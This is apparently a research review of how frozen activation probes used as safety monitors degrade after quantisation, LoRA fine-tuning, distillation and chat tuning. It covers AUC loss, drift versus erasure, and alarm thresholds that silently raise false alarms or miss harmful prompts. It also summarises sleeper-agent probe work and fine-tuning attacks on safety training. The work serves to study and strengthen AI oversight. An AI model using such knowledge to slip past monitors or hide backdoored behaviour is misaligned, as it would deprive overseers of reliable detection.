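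Only 16 of the 840 quantised cells had a big drop. With any cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells had one, compared with more than 35% of the cells in every fine-tuning row.

Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them. The geometry of a probe also suggests that quantisation should affect it less than fine-tuning does. Rounding adds small errors across thousands of dimensions, and most of them should cancel in the probe's score, w·x. Fine-tuning tends to shift the activations for similar prompts in a common direction. If it shifts harmful and harmless prompts by different amounts along w, the probe ranks them less accurately.

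Another group found a similar difference between quantisation and fine-tuning with probes that detect privacy attacks. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), Das and Fioretto report test accuracies above 90% at all but the earliest layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, whether it ran at 4, 8 or 16 bits. When they moved trained probes to a fine-tuned version of the same model, accuracy fell at most layers. They recommend retraining the probes, since that takes little compute.

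The LoRA and merged-LoRA rows are nearly identical because merging an adapter only rearranges the arithmetic. The two sets of cells with big drops overlapped by 98%. Duan included the merged versions to check the measurements, which passed, but they add almost no evidence about fine-tuning. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight separately trained adapters, four per model, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training prompts. The percentages are therefore less certain than they would be if the cells were independent.

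Duan also calls QLoRA "especially damaging" and suspects that the cause is further training on a quantised model. The table can't establish this, because the QLoRA row contains only the safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages the safety adapter with two others. The difference may come from the training data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same refusal data and tested frozen probes on both. Neither type of adapter was consistently worse for the probes.

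### Which probes went stale

Results differed as much between tasks as between updates. Duan's rates for each task pool all twelve updates, and a third of the cells are quantised ones in which little changed. Only 16 quantised cells had big drops, none of them on the high-stakes task, so one can work out the rates for fine-tunes alone to within a few percentage points.

| Task | Median starting AUC | Median change in AUC | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tunes only | Operational failures, all updates |
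|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

Most of the personal-information probe's big drops came from fine-tuning conditions other than the two that directly retrained how the model handles personal details. Duan thinks the retraining in those two, the privacy adapter and its merged copy, made the drops worse. But they are only two of the seven conditions and supply 120 of the task's 420 fine-tuning cells. Even if all 120 had big drops, at least 224 of the other 300 did too, or about 75%.

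Duan also suggests that the model may store fine details of the text, such as whether it contains a phone number, in directions where activations vary little and which training easily disturbs. Nobody has tested this. The rate of operational failures is also high because a probe that starts at 0.85 needs to lose only 0.15 to fall below 0.70, while one that starts at 0.99 must lose almost twice as much.

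The refusal-compliance probe, by contrast, mostly kept working after the safety adapters retrained refusal, the behaviour that XSTest was designed to examine. So the subject of a fine-tune is a poor guide to which probes it will break, and a probe's name is not much better. The harmfulness and refusal-compliance probes both detect harmful prompts, but the harmfulness probe had big drops in about half of its fine-tuning cells and the refusal-compliance probe in about a tenth. The prompts used to train and test a probe seem to matter as much as the concept it is supposed to detect.

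The high-stakes result deserves less weight, because real users don't write from matched templates. Duan treats it as a diagnostic. Leaving it out raises the big-drop rates to 47.6% for LoRA and 58.9% for QLoRA, and to 2.5% for quantisation, so the main finding does not rest on it. It does show how AUC can understate a loss. The high-stakes probe's median AUC fell by just 0.014, but at a false-positive rate of 1% its median recall fell by 0.117, more than any other probe's. (That number is rough. A test set of about 300 prompts has some 150 negatives, so a rate of 1% means one or two false alarms.)

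Probes had nearly the same AUC on quantised models as on the originals at every depth. Fine-tuning lowered AUC at most of the six layers, and QLoRA lowered it most around the middle. Duan gives all six layers equal weight, but an operator would normally deploy one probe at the layer where it works best. The 43% is a share of cells, so it doesn't measure the chance that a deployed monitor will fail after a LoRA update.

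### Drift or erasure

Fine-tuning can break a frozen probe by moving the information to a direction the probe does not measure, which researchers call drift, or by removing the information altogether, which they call erasure. Drift is less serious because a new probe, or a correction to the old one, can restore the monitor.

To tell them apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations and computed how much of the lost AUC they recovered:

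(retrained AUC − frozen AUC) / (original AUC − frozen AUC)

If a probe fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and a retrained one reached 0.948, the recovery would be 0.098/0.10, or 98%. The median recovery over 42 cells was 0.981. The early work by Jain and colleagues lacked this comparison with frozen probes. In Duan's cells, the information was usually still linearly readable when the old probe had lost it. A label-free map between the two models' activations repaired all 111 of the stale cells on which Duan tried it, which is another sign of drift.

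Forty-two cells is a small sample compared with the 768 that had big drops, and even with a median near 1, the property may have been erased in some of them. A retrained probe may also succeed by using a different cue from the old probe. The property would then still be detectable, but the model might no longer represent it in the same way.

Retraining a probe doesn't always work this well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes for state that a model tracks from its context, as the model underwent reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The paper notes that this does not separate rotation from information loss. The drop is also a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning leaves probes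 unaffected, even though Tsatsos found that activations barely moved in the checkpoints available to him.

Duan checked whether the staleness was due to a single unusual adapter or to reading at the last token of the prompt. Three independently trained safety adapters gave median changes that differed by at most 0.024. Probes on the model's replies did no better than probes on the prompt, and in a 12-cell comparison their AUC fell by 0.082, against 0.030 for the prompt probes.

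### XSTest probes that did degrade

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of this experiment and got a different result on the task where Duan's probes had been most stable. They trained XSTest probes on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5, using 315 prompts for training and 135 for testing, at the same six layers. Then they quantised the models or fine-tuned them to refuse.

Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe conversations. Half of the examples kept their original safe replies. In the other half, which had unsafe prompts, they replaced each reply with one of five short stock refusals. They trained rank-16 adapters for one pass through the data. Each fine-tuning figure below is an average over six layers and nine runs, with three adapter seeds and three splits of the prompts.

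| Update | Mean change in AUC, Qwen2.5-3B | Mean change in AUC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |

Fine-tuning was again much worse than quantisation. Doubling the number of examples made no consistent difference. The 3-billion-parameter model is a partial exception to the rule that quantisation is harmless, since NF4 cost its probes about as much AUC as Duan's typical LoRA fine-tune cost, with most of the loss at a single layer. (The paper's own proposal, a probe that reads distances to a set of reference prompts across several layers, lost less under every fine-tune.)

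Differences between the models partly explain why one study found a median loss of 0.005 and the other a mean loss of 0.05 to 0.10 on the same test set. Duan's smaller model was Gemma-2-2B-it, although Bakker and Louizos describe their two Qwen models as the ones in Duan's experiments. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen appears in both studies, and its probes lost less than those of the smaller Qwen.

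The averages also cover different conditions. Duan's median for XSTest includes quantised models and adapters for general instructions and privacy, while Bakker and Louizos report refusal tuning on its own. But pooling can't explain the whole difference. Duan's XSTest probes had 50 big drops, and even if all of them occurred under the three safety-tuned conditions, they would account for only 28% of those conditions' 180 cells.

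One probe's large loss can lower the mean even when most probes lose nothing. For example, if the probe at one layer loses 0.30 and the probes at the other five lose nothing, the mean loss is 0.05 and the median is zero. So the two sets of results may be closer than they look.

The remaining disagreement could come from the training data. Stock refusals teach the model to make one particular decision at the exact token where the XSTest probes read its activations. Duan's safety data may have had a weaker effect at that token, but the paper doesn't give the learning rate or the number of training examples. Layer-by-layer results for Duan's safety adapters alone would show how much of the disagreement is real.

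### A study in which no probe went stale

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applied Duan's criteria to their own harmfulness probes and found far less damage. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with rank-16 LoRA on three datasets, one for general instructions and two for safety, stopping after 25, 100 and 400 steps. The average AUC of their five probes did not drop by 0.05 or fall below 0.70 in any of the nine runs. The largest drop was 0.047, in a run whose training data overlapped with the test prompts.

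Shire and Kim's updates were not obviously gentler. Their adapters had the same rank and learning rate as Bakker and Louizos's, and the same rank as Duan's. The probes were different. Shire and Kim chose the layer with the best AUC before the update, averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt, and fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, whereas Duan used about 600 at most.

They also used a much stronger penalty on large weights. This matters because, with a few hundred training prompts in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, many different vectors w separate the prompts perfectly. With a weak penalty, logistic regression is freer to put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary, and a small movement along such a direction then changes the score a lot. Sadeghi and Becker's formula for the best linear detector also gives more weight to these directions, which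 works well only while the model stays unchanged.

Shire and Kim have some direct evidence that the penalty matters. They measured AUC loss across public updates, such as the move from a base model to its chat version. The largest loss at any layer they measured was 0.106 with their chosen penalty and 0.157 with the software's weaker default, which Bakker and Louizos used. No one has yet varied the penalty, the number of prompts and the choice of tokens one at a time on the same fine-tunes. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that some of the staleness in Duan's benchmark comes from fragile probes, and that a better-fitted probe would still work after many of the same updates.

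It's also unclear whether these results hold for larger models and more extensive retraining. Duan's models have 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the benchmark's adapters are all small, but a developer releasing a new version of a large model may retrain every weight on far more data.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with dozens of probes may not want to retest them all after every update. Duan therefore trained standard machine-learning models, such as random forests, to predict the change in AUC from information available before running the updated model. The inputs included the task, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and geometric measurements such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

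A simple lookup table of how badly each type of update hurt probes at each layer already predicts the damage fairly well, so Duan compared the learned predictors with the best of eight such tables. In each test, Duan left one group out of the training data and scored how well each method ranked that group's cells from most to least damaged. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one.

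| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan set a gain of 0.05 in advance as the threshold for success, and the predictor reached it in every test except the one with an unseen model. When an operator could retest only 30% of the cells, following the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives.

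The predictor is useful for deciding what to test first, and Duan calls it "triage, not certification". With all its inputs, its average error was 0.024, about half the size of a big drop, so its forecasts are often too imprecise to determine whether a given probe will have one. It doesn't use the updated model's activations, so it would give the same forecast for a fine-tune that went normally and one that went badly wrong. It also added least for operators with a new model and no record of past updates, who most need a forecast.

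Probes that read prompts are easy to retest. A label such as "harmful" describes the prompt and stays correct when the model changes, so the operator can run a few hundred stored prompts through the new model and recompute the AUC. Probes that read the model's replies take more work to retest, because the updated model produces new replies and someone has to label them.

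## Base-model probes on instruction-tuned and distilled reasoning models

In October 2026, Tsatsos tested probes for unsafe requests that had been trained on four base models. Without retraining, the probes ranked prompts about as well on the distilled and chat versions as on the base models. This is unexpected because small adapters broke many of Duan's probes, and DeepSeek's distillation and a developer's full chat tuning both involve far more training than a small adapter.

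### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The two kinds deliberately share alarming words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. This meant that the test prompts were always of a type missing from the training data. The results are averages over the eight choices of test group.

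The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight prompt tokens. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups. All models received the prompts as plain text without a chat template, so a base model and its successors processed the same tokens.

| Base model (probe's AUC on it) | Successor | Frozen probe's AUC | AUC of successor's own probe | Rotation |
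|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
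| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The change in the frozen probe's AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. Only the largest gain, on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, was clearly different from zero. A modest loss is still possible, since the 95% intervals for the distilled models extend as low as −0.045. Those intervals are too narrow, because any two of the eight probes share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families is more convincing than any single result.

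The comparison with the base model also makes the frozen probes look better than they are. Unsafe prompts were easier to separate from safe ones in all eight successors, so a probe trained on the successor did better than the original had done on the base model. The frozen probes kept their old accuracy but scored 0.006 to 0.033 below these new probes, missing most of the improvement that retraining would have brought.

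Tsatsos repeated the test on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The gap to a new probe was sometimes larger here, at about 0.06 for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. But on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe beat the new one by almost 0.03. All of these probes were trained only on XSTest, and a probe that fits XSTest better does not always do better on other prompts.

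### Why a rotation of 35° did so little harm

The rotation in the table is the angle between two models' safety directions. A safety direction is the mean activation on XSTest's unsafe prompts minus the mean on its safe prompts. Before comparing the directions, Tsatsos divided each dimension by its spread in the base model, because a few dimensions of the residual stream have very large values. Without this step, the cosine between one pair of models' directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out.

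How much accuracy should a given angle cost? Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread σ, and their means lie d′σ apart. The number d′ measures how well the classes are separated. Now pick one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean d′σ and spread σ√2, since the variances add. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

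AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal size in the successor's activation space, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best probe points from one centre to the other and gets the full separation d′, which is the distance between the centres divided by σ. A frozen probe at an angle θ to that line measures only d′σ cos θ of the distance, while the spread of its scores is still σ. It should therefore keep a fraction cos θ of the successor's class separation.

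For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, the calculation goes as follows:

- The successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.923, which gives d′ = √2 × 1.425 = 2.02.
- The frozen probe has an AUC of 0.903, which gives d′ = √2 × 1.299 = 1.84.
- The share kept is 1.84/2.02, or about 0.91, whereas cos 31.2° is only 0.86.

Even a probe that kept a 0.86 share of the separation would have had an AUC of 0.889, which is 0.034 below the successor's own probe and 0.010 below the base model's score. AUC changes slowly near the top of its range, so a probe can lose a seventh of its separation with little drop in AUC.

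A probe can have the same AUC after a large rotation. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in both. In the base model, the class means differ by (2, 0), and the probe reads only the first dimension. In the successor, the means differ by (2, 1.2), so the safety direction has rotated by 31°. The frozen probe still measures a difference of 2, so its AUC is still 0.92. A new probe could use the second dimension too and reach 0.95. The frozen probe therefore captures 86% of the separation now available (cos 31° ≈ 0.86), with no loss in AUC.

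If the spread in the second dimension were 3 instead of 1, the new probe would gain almost nothing from that dimension. The frozen probe would keep 98% of the available separation, even though the safety direction had rotated by the same angle. Real activations spread much more in some directions than in others, so the angle can easily overstate how much separation the frozen probe loses.

The four distilled models fit this picture. Averaged over the eight groups, their frozen probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, 6 to 16 percentage points more than the angles predicted. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four values, each with a wide interval. The chat models don't show this pattern. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe kept 88% of the separation, less than the 95% predicted from the angle of 17.4°. The angle for the distilled version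 of the same base was almost twice as large, which predicts a greater loss, but the probe kept slightly more of the separation there.

Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated many directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. In three model families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have shifted the model's representations as a whole, which is a reason not to treat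 a 35° rotation as evidence that reasoning training damaged its representation of harm.

### What the probes were reading

Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts to check whether the activations gave the probes an advantage over the words alone. The best classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base-model probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

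On OR-Bench the same text classifier scored 0.640, and the advantage of the probes was much smaller in three of the four families:

| Base model | Base probe's AUC | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 | 59% | 35% |
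| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 | 81% | 29% |

The last two columns use the probe's default threshold, at which it considers a prompt equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. They could evidently recognise a sensitive topic, but they were much worse at telling whether a request on that topic was actually harmful. (The labels in OR-Bench come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.)

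A probe can transfer well and still be weak, and an operator who checks only the change in AUC, the usual measure of transfer, would miss this. By that measure, the Llama probe transferred very well to the distilled model, where its AUC on OR-Bench rose by 0.042. But before transfer, its AUC was only 0.03 above that of a classifier that counts characters, so there was little performance to preserve.

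The same check is useful after an attack on a model's safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied frozen harmfulness probes to versions of Llama-3.1-8B compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples. Across four depths and three attacks, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier based on the words. The frozen probe clearly outperformed that classifier at the best depth but barely did so at the worst.

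### Supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change

The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos tried were too close to their base models to be a useful test. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 on them, and Tsatsos left them out of the main study. The coding run in the last section, where a frozen probe got clearly worse, is a more informative case of reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute for AI releases a checkpoint of its open OLMo models after each stage of post-training, so researchers can examine the stages separately. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Shire and Kim summarise, tested frozen probes after each of these stages in OLMo-3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. It compared them with probes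 refitted at each stage and found that most of the gap between the two appeared after the supervised stage.

Another probe's direction changed in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, one at each training stage of a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo. The directions from the supervised, preference-tuned and final reasoning models had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but the base model's direction had a cosine with them of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Those values are still high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions usually have a cosine near zero.

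Supervised fine-tuning can also make a property easier for probes to read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probe accuracy for the state OLMo-2-7B tracks from its context rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model's recall failures fell over the same stage, from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes on each version of OLMo-3 to distinguish true statements from false ones. These probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model, however many labelled examples they were trained on.

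These results explain why Tsatsos's frozen probes could keep their old accuracy and still fall behind newly fitted ones. Supervised training turns the direction somewhat, so a frozen probe misses part of the available separation, but the training also increases that separation, which makes up for the loss. A probe fitted after the supervised stage is probably at less risk from preference tuning and reinforcement learning, at least in models like OLMo.

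A base model can still be a good place to fit a probe. *The Base Case* (2026), a second anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, trained safety probes on base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and tested each on the other checkpoints. The probes could still rank prompts, and according to the paper's full title, those trained on the base model "best withstand post-training and fine-tuning". However, alarm thresholds drifted, and they drifted more when the update started from a base model than from a post-trained one.

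### Refused knowledge, privacy and sleeper agents

All of Tsatsos's probes detect unsafe requests. The first direct test of moving probes from base to chat models instead concerned answers that a chat model refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models for figures such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They wanted to know only what the model would say, and did not treat any answer as true.

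Shrivastava and Holtzman used the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B. The base models directly answered questions about countries and occupations that the chat models refused. The researchers then gave each base model the harmless sentence "This document describes [country or occupation]" and trained a linear probe to predict the model's earlier answer from its activation at the last token. They applied the probe to the chat model's activations on the same sentence and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave when jailbroken, meaning when a specially written prompt stopped it from refusing.

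On many questions, the base-model probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did best on countries and much worse on political figures and invented names. The paper concludes that probes "sometimes" transfer, but Tsatsos writes "often" when summarizing it.

A low score in this experiment is hard to interpret because it could come from drift or from chat tuning changing the answer itself. In the second case, a probe could read the old answer perfectly and still score low. In many of the cases where transfer failed, a probe trained on the chat model also did poorly, so there may have been little linear information to find. High scores are more informative because a probe can only score high if neither drift nor changed answers are severe. They suggest that refusal training often hides an answer without removing it.

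The privacy probes in *NeuroFilter*, which detect attempts to make an AI agent reveal personal information to the wrong recipient, did worse. As mentioned in the last section, they lost accuracy when Das and Fioretto moved them from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, though probes at several of the later layers still worked well. The paper reports similar results for the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the pair on which Tsatsos found the largest gain in AUC on XSTest.

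The two findings are compatible. Das and Fioretto measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold and can fall while AUC stays the same. They also report results for every layer, including ones that no operator would choose. The two findings also concern different properties, and Das and Fioretto found that even two kinds of privacy violation had almost perpendicular directions in the same model. A result for one safety probe is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both seem to concern misuse.

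Anthropic's April 2024 work on sleeper agents shows a different pattern of transfer. The team built probes to predict when such a model would switch to its hidden behaviour. They took the model's activation after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and subtracted its activation after the same question with the answer "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although neither question-answer pair mentioned the trigger or the behaviour.

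The method worked on sleeper agents made from several base models, but the team fitted a new direction for each one. Tsatsos notes that they also remarked that directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals, but only if the agents came from the same base model. One would expect this if only models fine-tuned from the same weights share coordinates.

These probes may have had an unusually easy task. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and the team suspects that the way it inserted the hidden behaviour made it stand out in the activations. The method found nothing in Claude 2 before sleeper training, as expected, because the model had no hidden behaviour to predict.

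### Why small adapters did more damage

None of Tsatsos's eight average AUCs on XSTest fell by 0.05 or more, while Duan found a drop of at least that size in 43% of the LoRA cases. The size of the update can't explain the difference, because the larger updates did less harm, but the two studies also differ in several other ways.

One difference is the choice of layer and token. Duan's figures pool six layers at the last token, whereas Tsatsos used the best-performing layer and averaged over eight tokens. Shire and Kim used probes similar to Tsatsos's in this respect and found that AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. When they chose new layers and read the last position of the chat template instead, AUC fell by as much as 0.048 in one of these tests. So a probe that averages over tokens at a well-chosen layer may be much more robust than a typical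 probe from Duan's benchmark.

Layer choice is unlikely to be the full explanation. Tsatsos also tested a simpler classifier at every layer, which scores a prompt by its position along the base model's safety direction. The largest loss at any layer was 0.030. This classifier is probably more robust than logistic regression because it gives no extra weight to directions in which the activations barely vary.

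The task also matters, but it does not fully explain the differing results either. Duan's most fragile probes detected personal information, and Das and Fioretto's privacy probes also lost accuracy, whereas Tsatsos tested only for unsafe requests. However, Bakker and Louizos's probes degraded on the same XSTest prompts that Tsatsos used.

Tsatsos's results on chat models may overstate how well the probes would work in deployment, because the models were given plain text. A deployed chat model receives each request inside a template, and refusal has to be determined at the last tokens before the reply. Tsatsos's probes never read those positions. Shire and Kim used the chat format in half of their tests, and AUC held up there too, as long as they averaged over the prompt.

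The training data may explain more than any of these. Training on the stock refusals that Bakker and Louizos used strongly pushes a model to change the activations that separate safe from unsafe requests. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, mostly meant to teach reasoning, changed the model far more overall, but little in them pushed it to change how it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The control directions support this explanation, since the safety direction rotated about as much as they did.

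The last section's explanation that a weak penalty on large weights could make probes fragile now looks weaker. Tsatsos used the same weak default penalty as Bakker and Louizos, with only about 400 training prompts per probe, and the probes still transferred. Averaging over eight tokens may have helped by making the activations less noisy.

Finally, the studies count failures differently. Duan counts each probe separately, whereas Tsatsos reports averages, which can hide individual losses. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per family, the probe for the distilled Llama model lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Duan would have counted both as big drops, but the average over all eight groups fell by only 0.019. With 50 to 75 test prompts in each group, some of that is noise, but an operator who cares about one kind of request should test the frozen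 probe on that kind separately.

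## A frozen alarm threshold after a model update

Duan, Tsatsos, and Bakker and Louizos judged frozen probes mainly by AUC, which can stay the same even when an outdated threshold makes the alarm unusable. Tsatsos's probes showed a hint of this problem. Shire and Kim point out that, at the default threshold, the probes flagged more benign but alarming prompts on the distilled models than on the base models, even though their AUC had held up.

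### How an alarm fails without any change in AUC

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An alarm threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If scores on harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the alarm catches 75% of them and the AUC is 0.98.

If an update raises every score by 1.3, each harmful prompt that outscored a benign one still does, so the AUC doesn't change. But about 15% of benign prompts scored at least 1.03 before the update, and all of these now trigger the alarm.

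| Change to every score | AUC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Add 1.3 | 0.98 | 15% | 98% |
| Subtract 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.01% | 26% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.98 | 6% | 93% |

An operator would probably notice fifteen times as many alarms. The third row is more worrying, because the alarm fires less often and misses three quarters of the harmful prompts.

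Even without an update, AUC is a poor measure of how well an alarm will work. It gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, though nobody would run a monitor that flags half of all harmless requests. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, instead evaluates jailbreak probes by averaging their detection rate over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This average is a better test of whether a probe has a usable threshold, but like AUC it depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same in all four rows of the table.

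### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim set each probe's alarm threshold on the old model so that 1% of a set of benign prompts reached it. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed and compared the false-positive rates of the old and new models on other benign prompts. They covered 16 updates between public models and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

In the first phase of nine tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second phase, also of nine tests, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in any of these 18 tests, and all of them would have met Duan's AUC criteria.

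| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → chat | 1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → supervised stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
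| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised → preference tuning | 2 | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 → v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest increase was on Mistral-7B, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, much as in the invented example. (The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) At one middle layer, the Mistral probe went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, which merely sound dangerous, to flagging 48%.

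Detection rose in all ten tests in which false alarms at least doubled. But when Mistral updated its chat model to version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the alarm caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUC fell by about 0.004 in that test, slightly less than in the test with the largest rise in false alarms, so an operator could not have used AUC to tell whether an update had raised false alarms or lowered detection. Version 0.2 also changed how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, so training may not be the only cause. This is the only such case, which is too few to estimate how often updates make an alarm miss many more harmful prompts.

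The failures also occurred with a nonlinear probe. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network as the probe in the first phase, false alarms at least doubled in seven of the nine tests.

### Why the two phases are hard to compare

The experiments don't establish that turning a base model into a chat model breaks thresholds while later updates mostly don't, because the two phases also differed in other ways. In the first phase, the old model was always a base model, and both models received each prompt as plain text. In the second, the chat models received prompts inside their own chat templates, and the probe averaged only over the tokens of the user's message. The phases also used mostly different prompts. Shire and Kim chose the second set of updates by a written rule before they had any results, but they had no such rule for the first.

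In both second-phase tests where false alarms at least doubled, the model's input changed along with its weights, so the weights may not be responsible for the increase. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system message that Llama 3's lacks. OLMo's base model received plain text, while its supervised fine-tuned successor received text in a chat template. The cause may not matter much to an operator, since a new release often brings a new template.

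Where the probe reads the activations also matters. When it read the last position of the template, with a newly chosen layer, false alarms in the Llama chat update at least halved instead of doubling, and they no longer doubled in any second-phase test. So even the direction of the failure can depend on the probe's design, and an operator can't assume that the table's result for an update will hold for another probe.

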